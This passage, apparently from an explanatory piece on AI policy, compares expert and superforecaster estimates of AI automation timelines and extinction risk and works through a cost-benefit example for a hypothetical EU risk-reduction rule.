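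AI researchers' forecasts are also inconsistent. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 researchers, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116, so an official relying on expert forecasts could have chosen either date.

In the best-known comparison of forecasts about catastrophes, a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median estimate among people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects was 0.38%. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Jones's estimate of how much to spend on prevention depends heavily on this probability.

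But an eightfold disagreement doesn't always change the decision. Suppose a European rule would remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction, and that each of the EU's 450 million lives is worth €4 million. Ignoring discounting and future generations, the rule is worth about €540 billion by the AI experts' estimate and €68 billion by the skilled forecasters'. Its benefits exceed its costs by both estimates if it costs €600 million a year until 2100, or about €45 billion in total, but only by the experts' estimate if it costs €3 billion a year, or €225 billion. An assessment could therefore use both forecasts and show which options have benefits greater than their costs under each.
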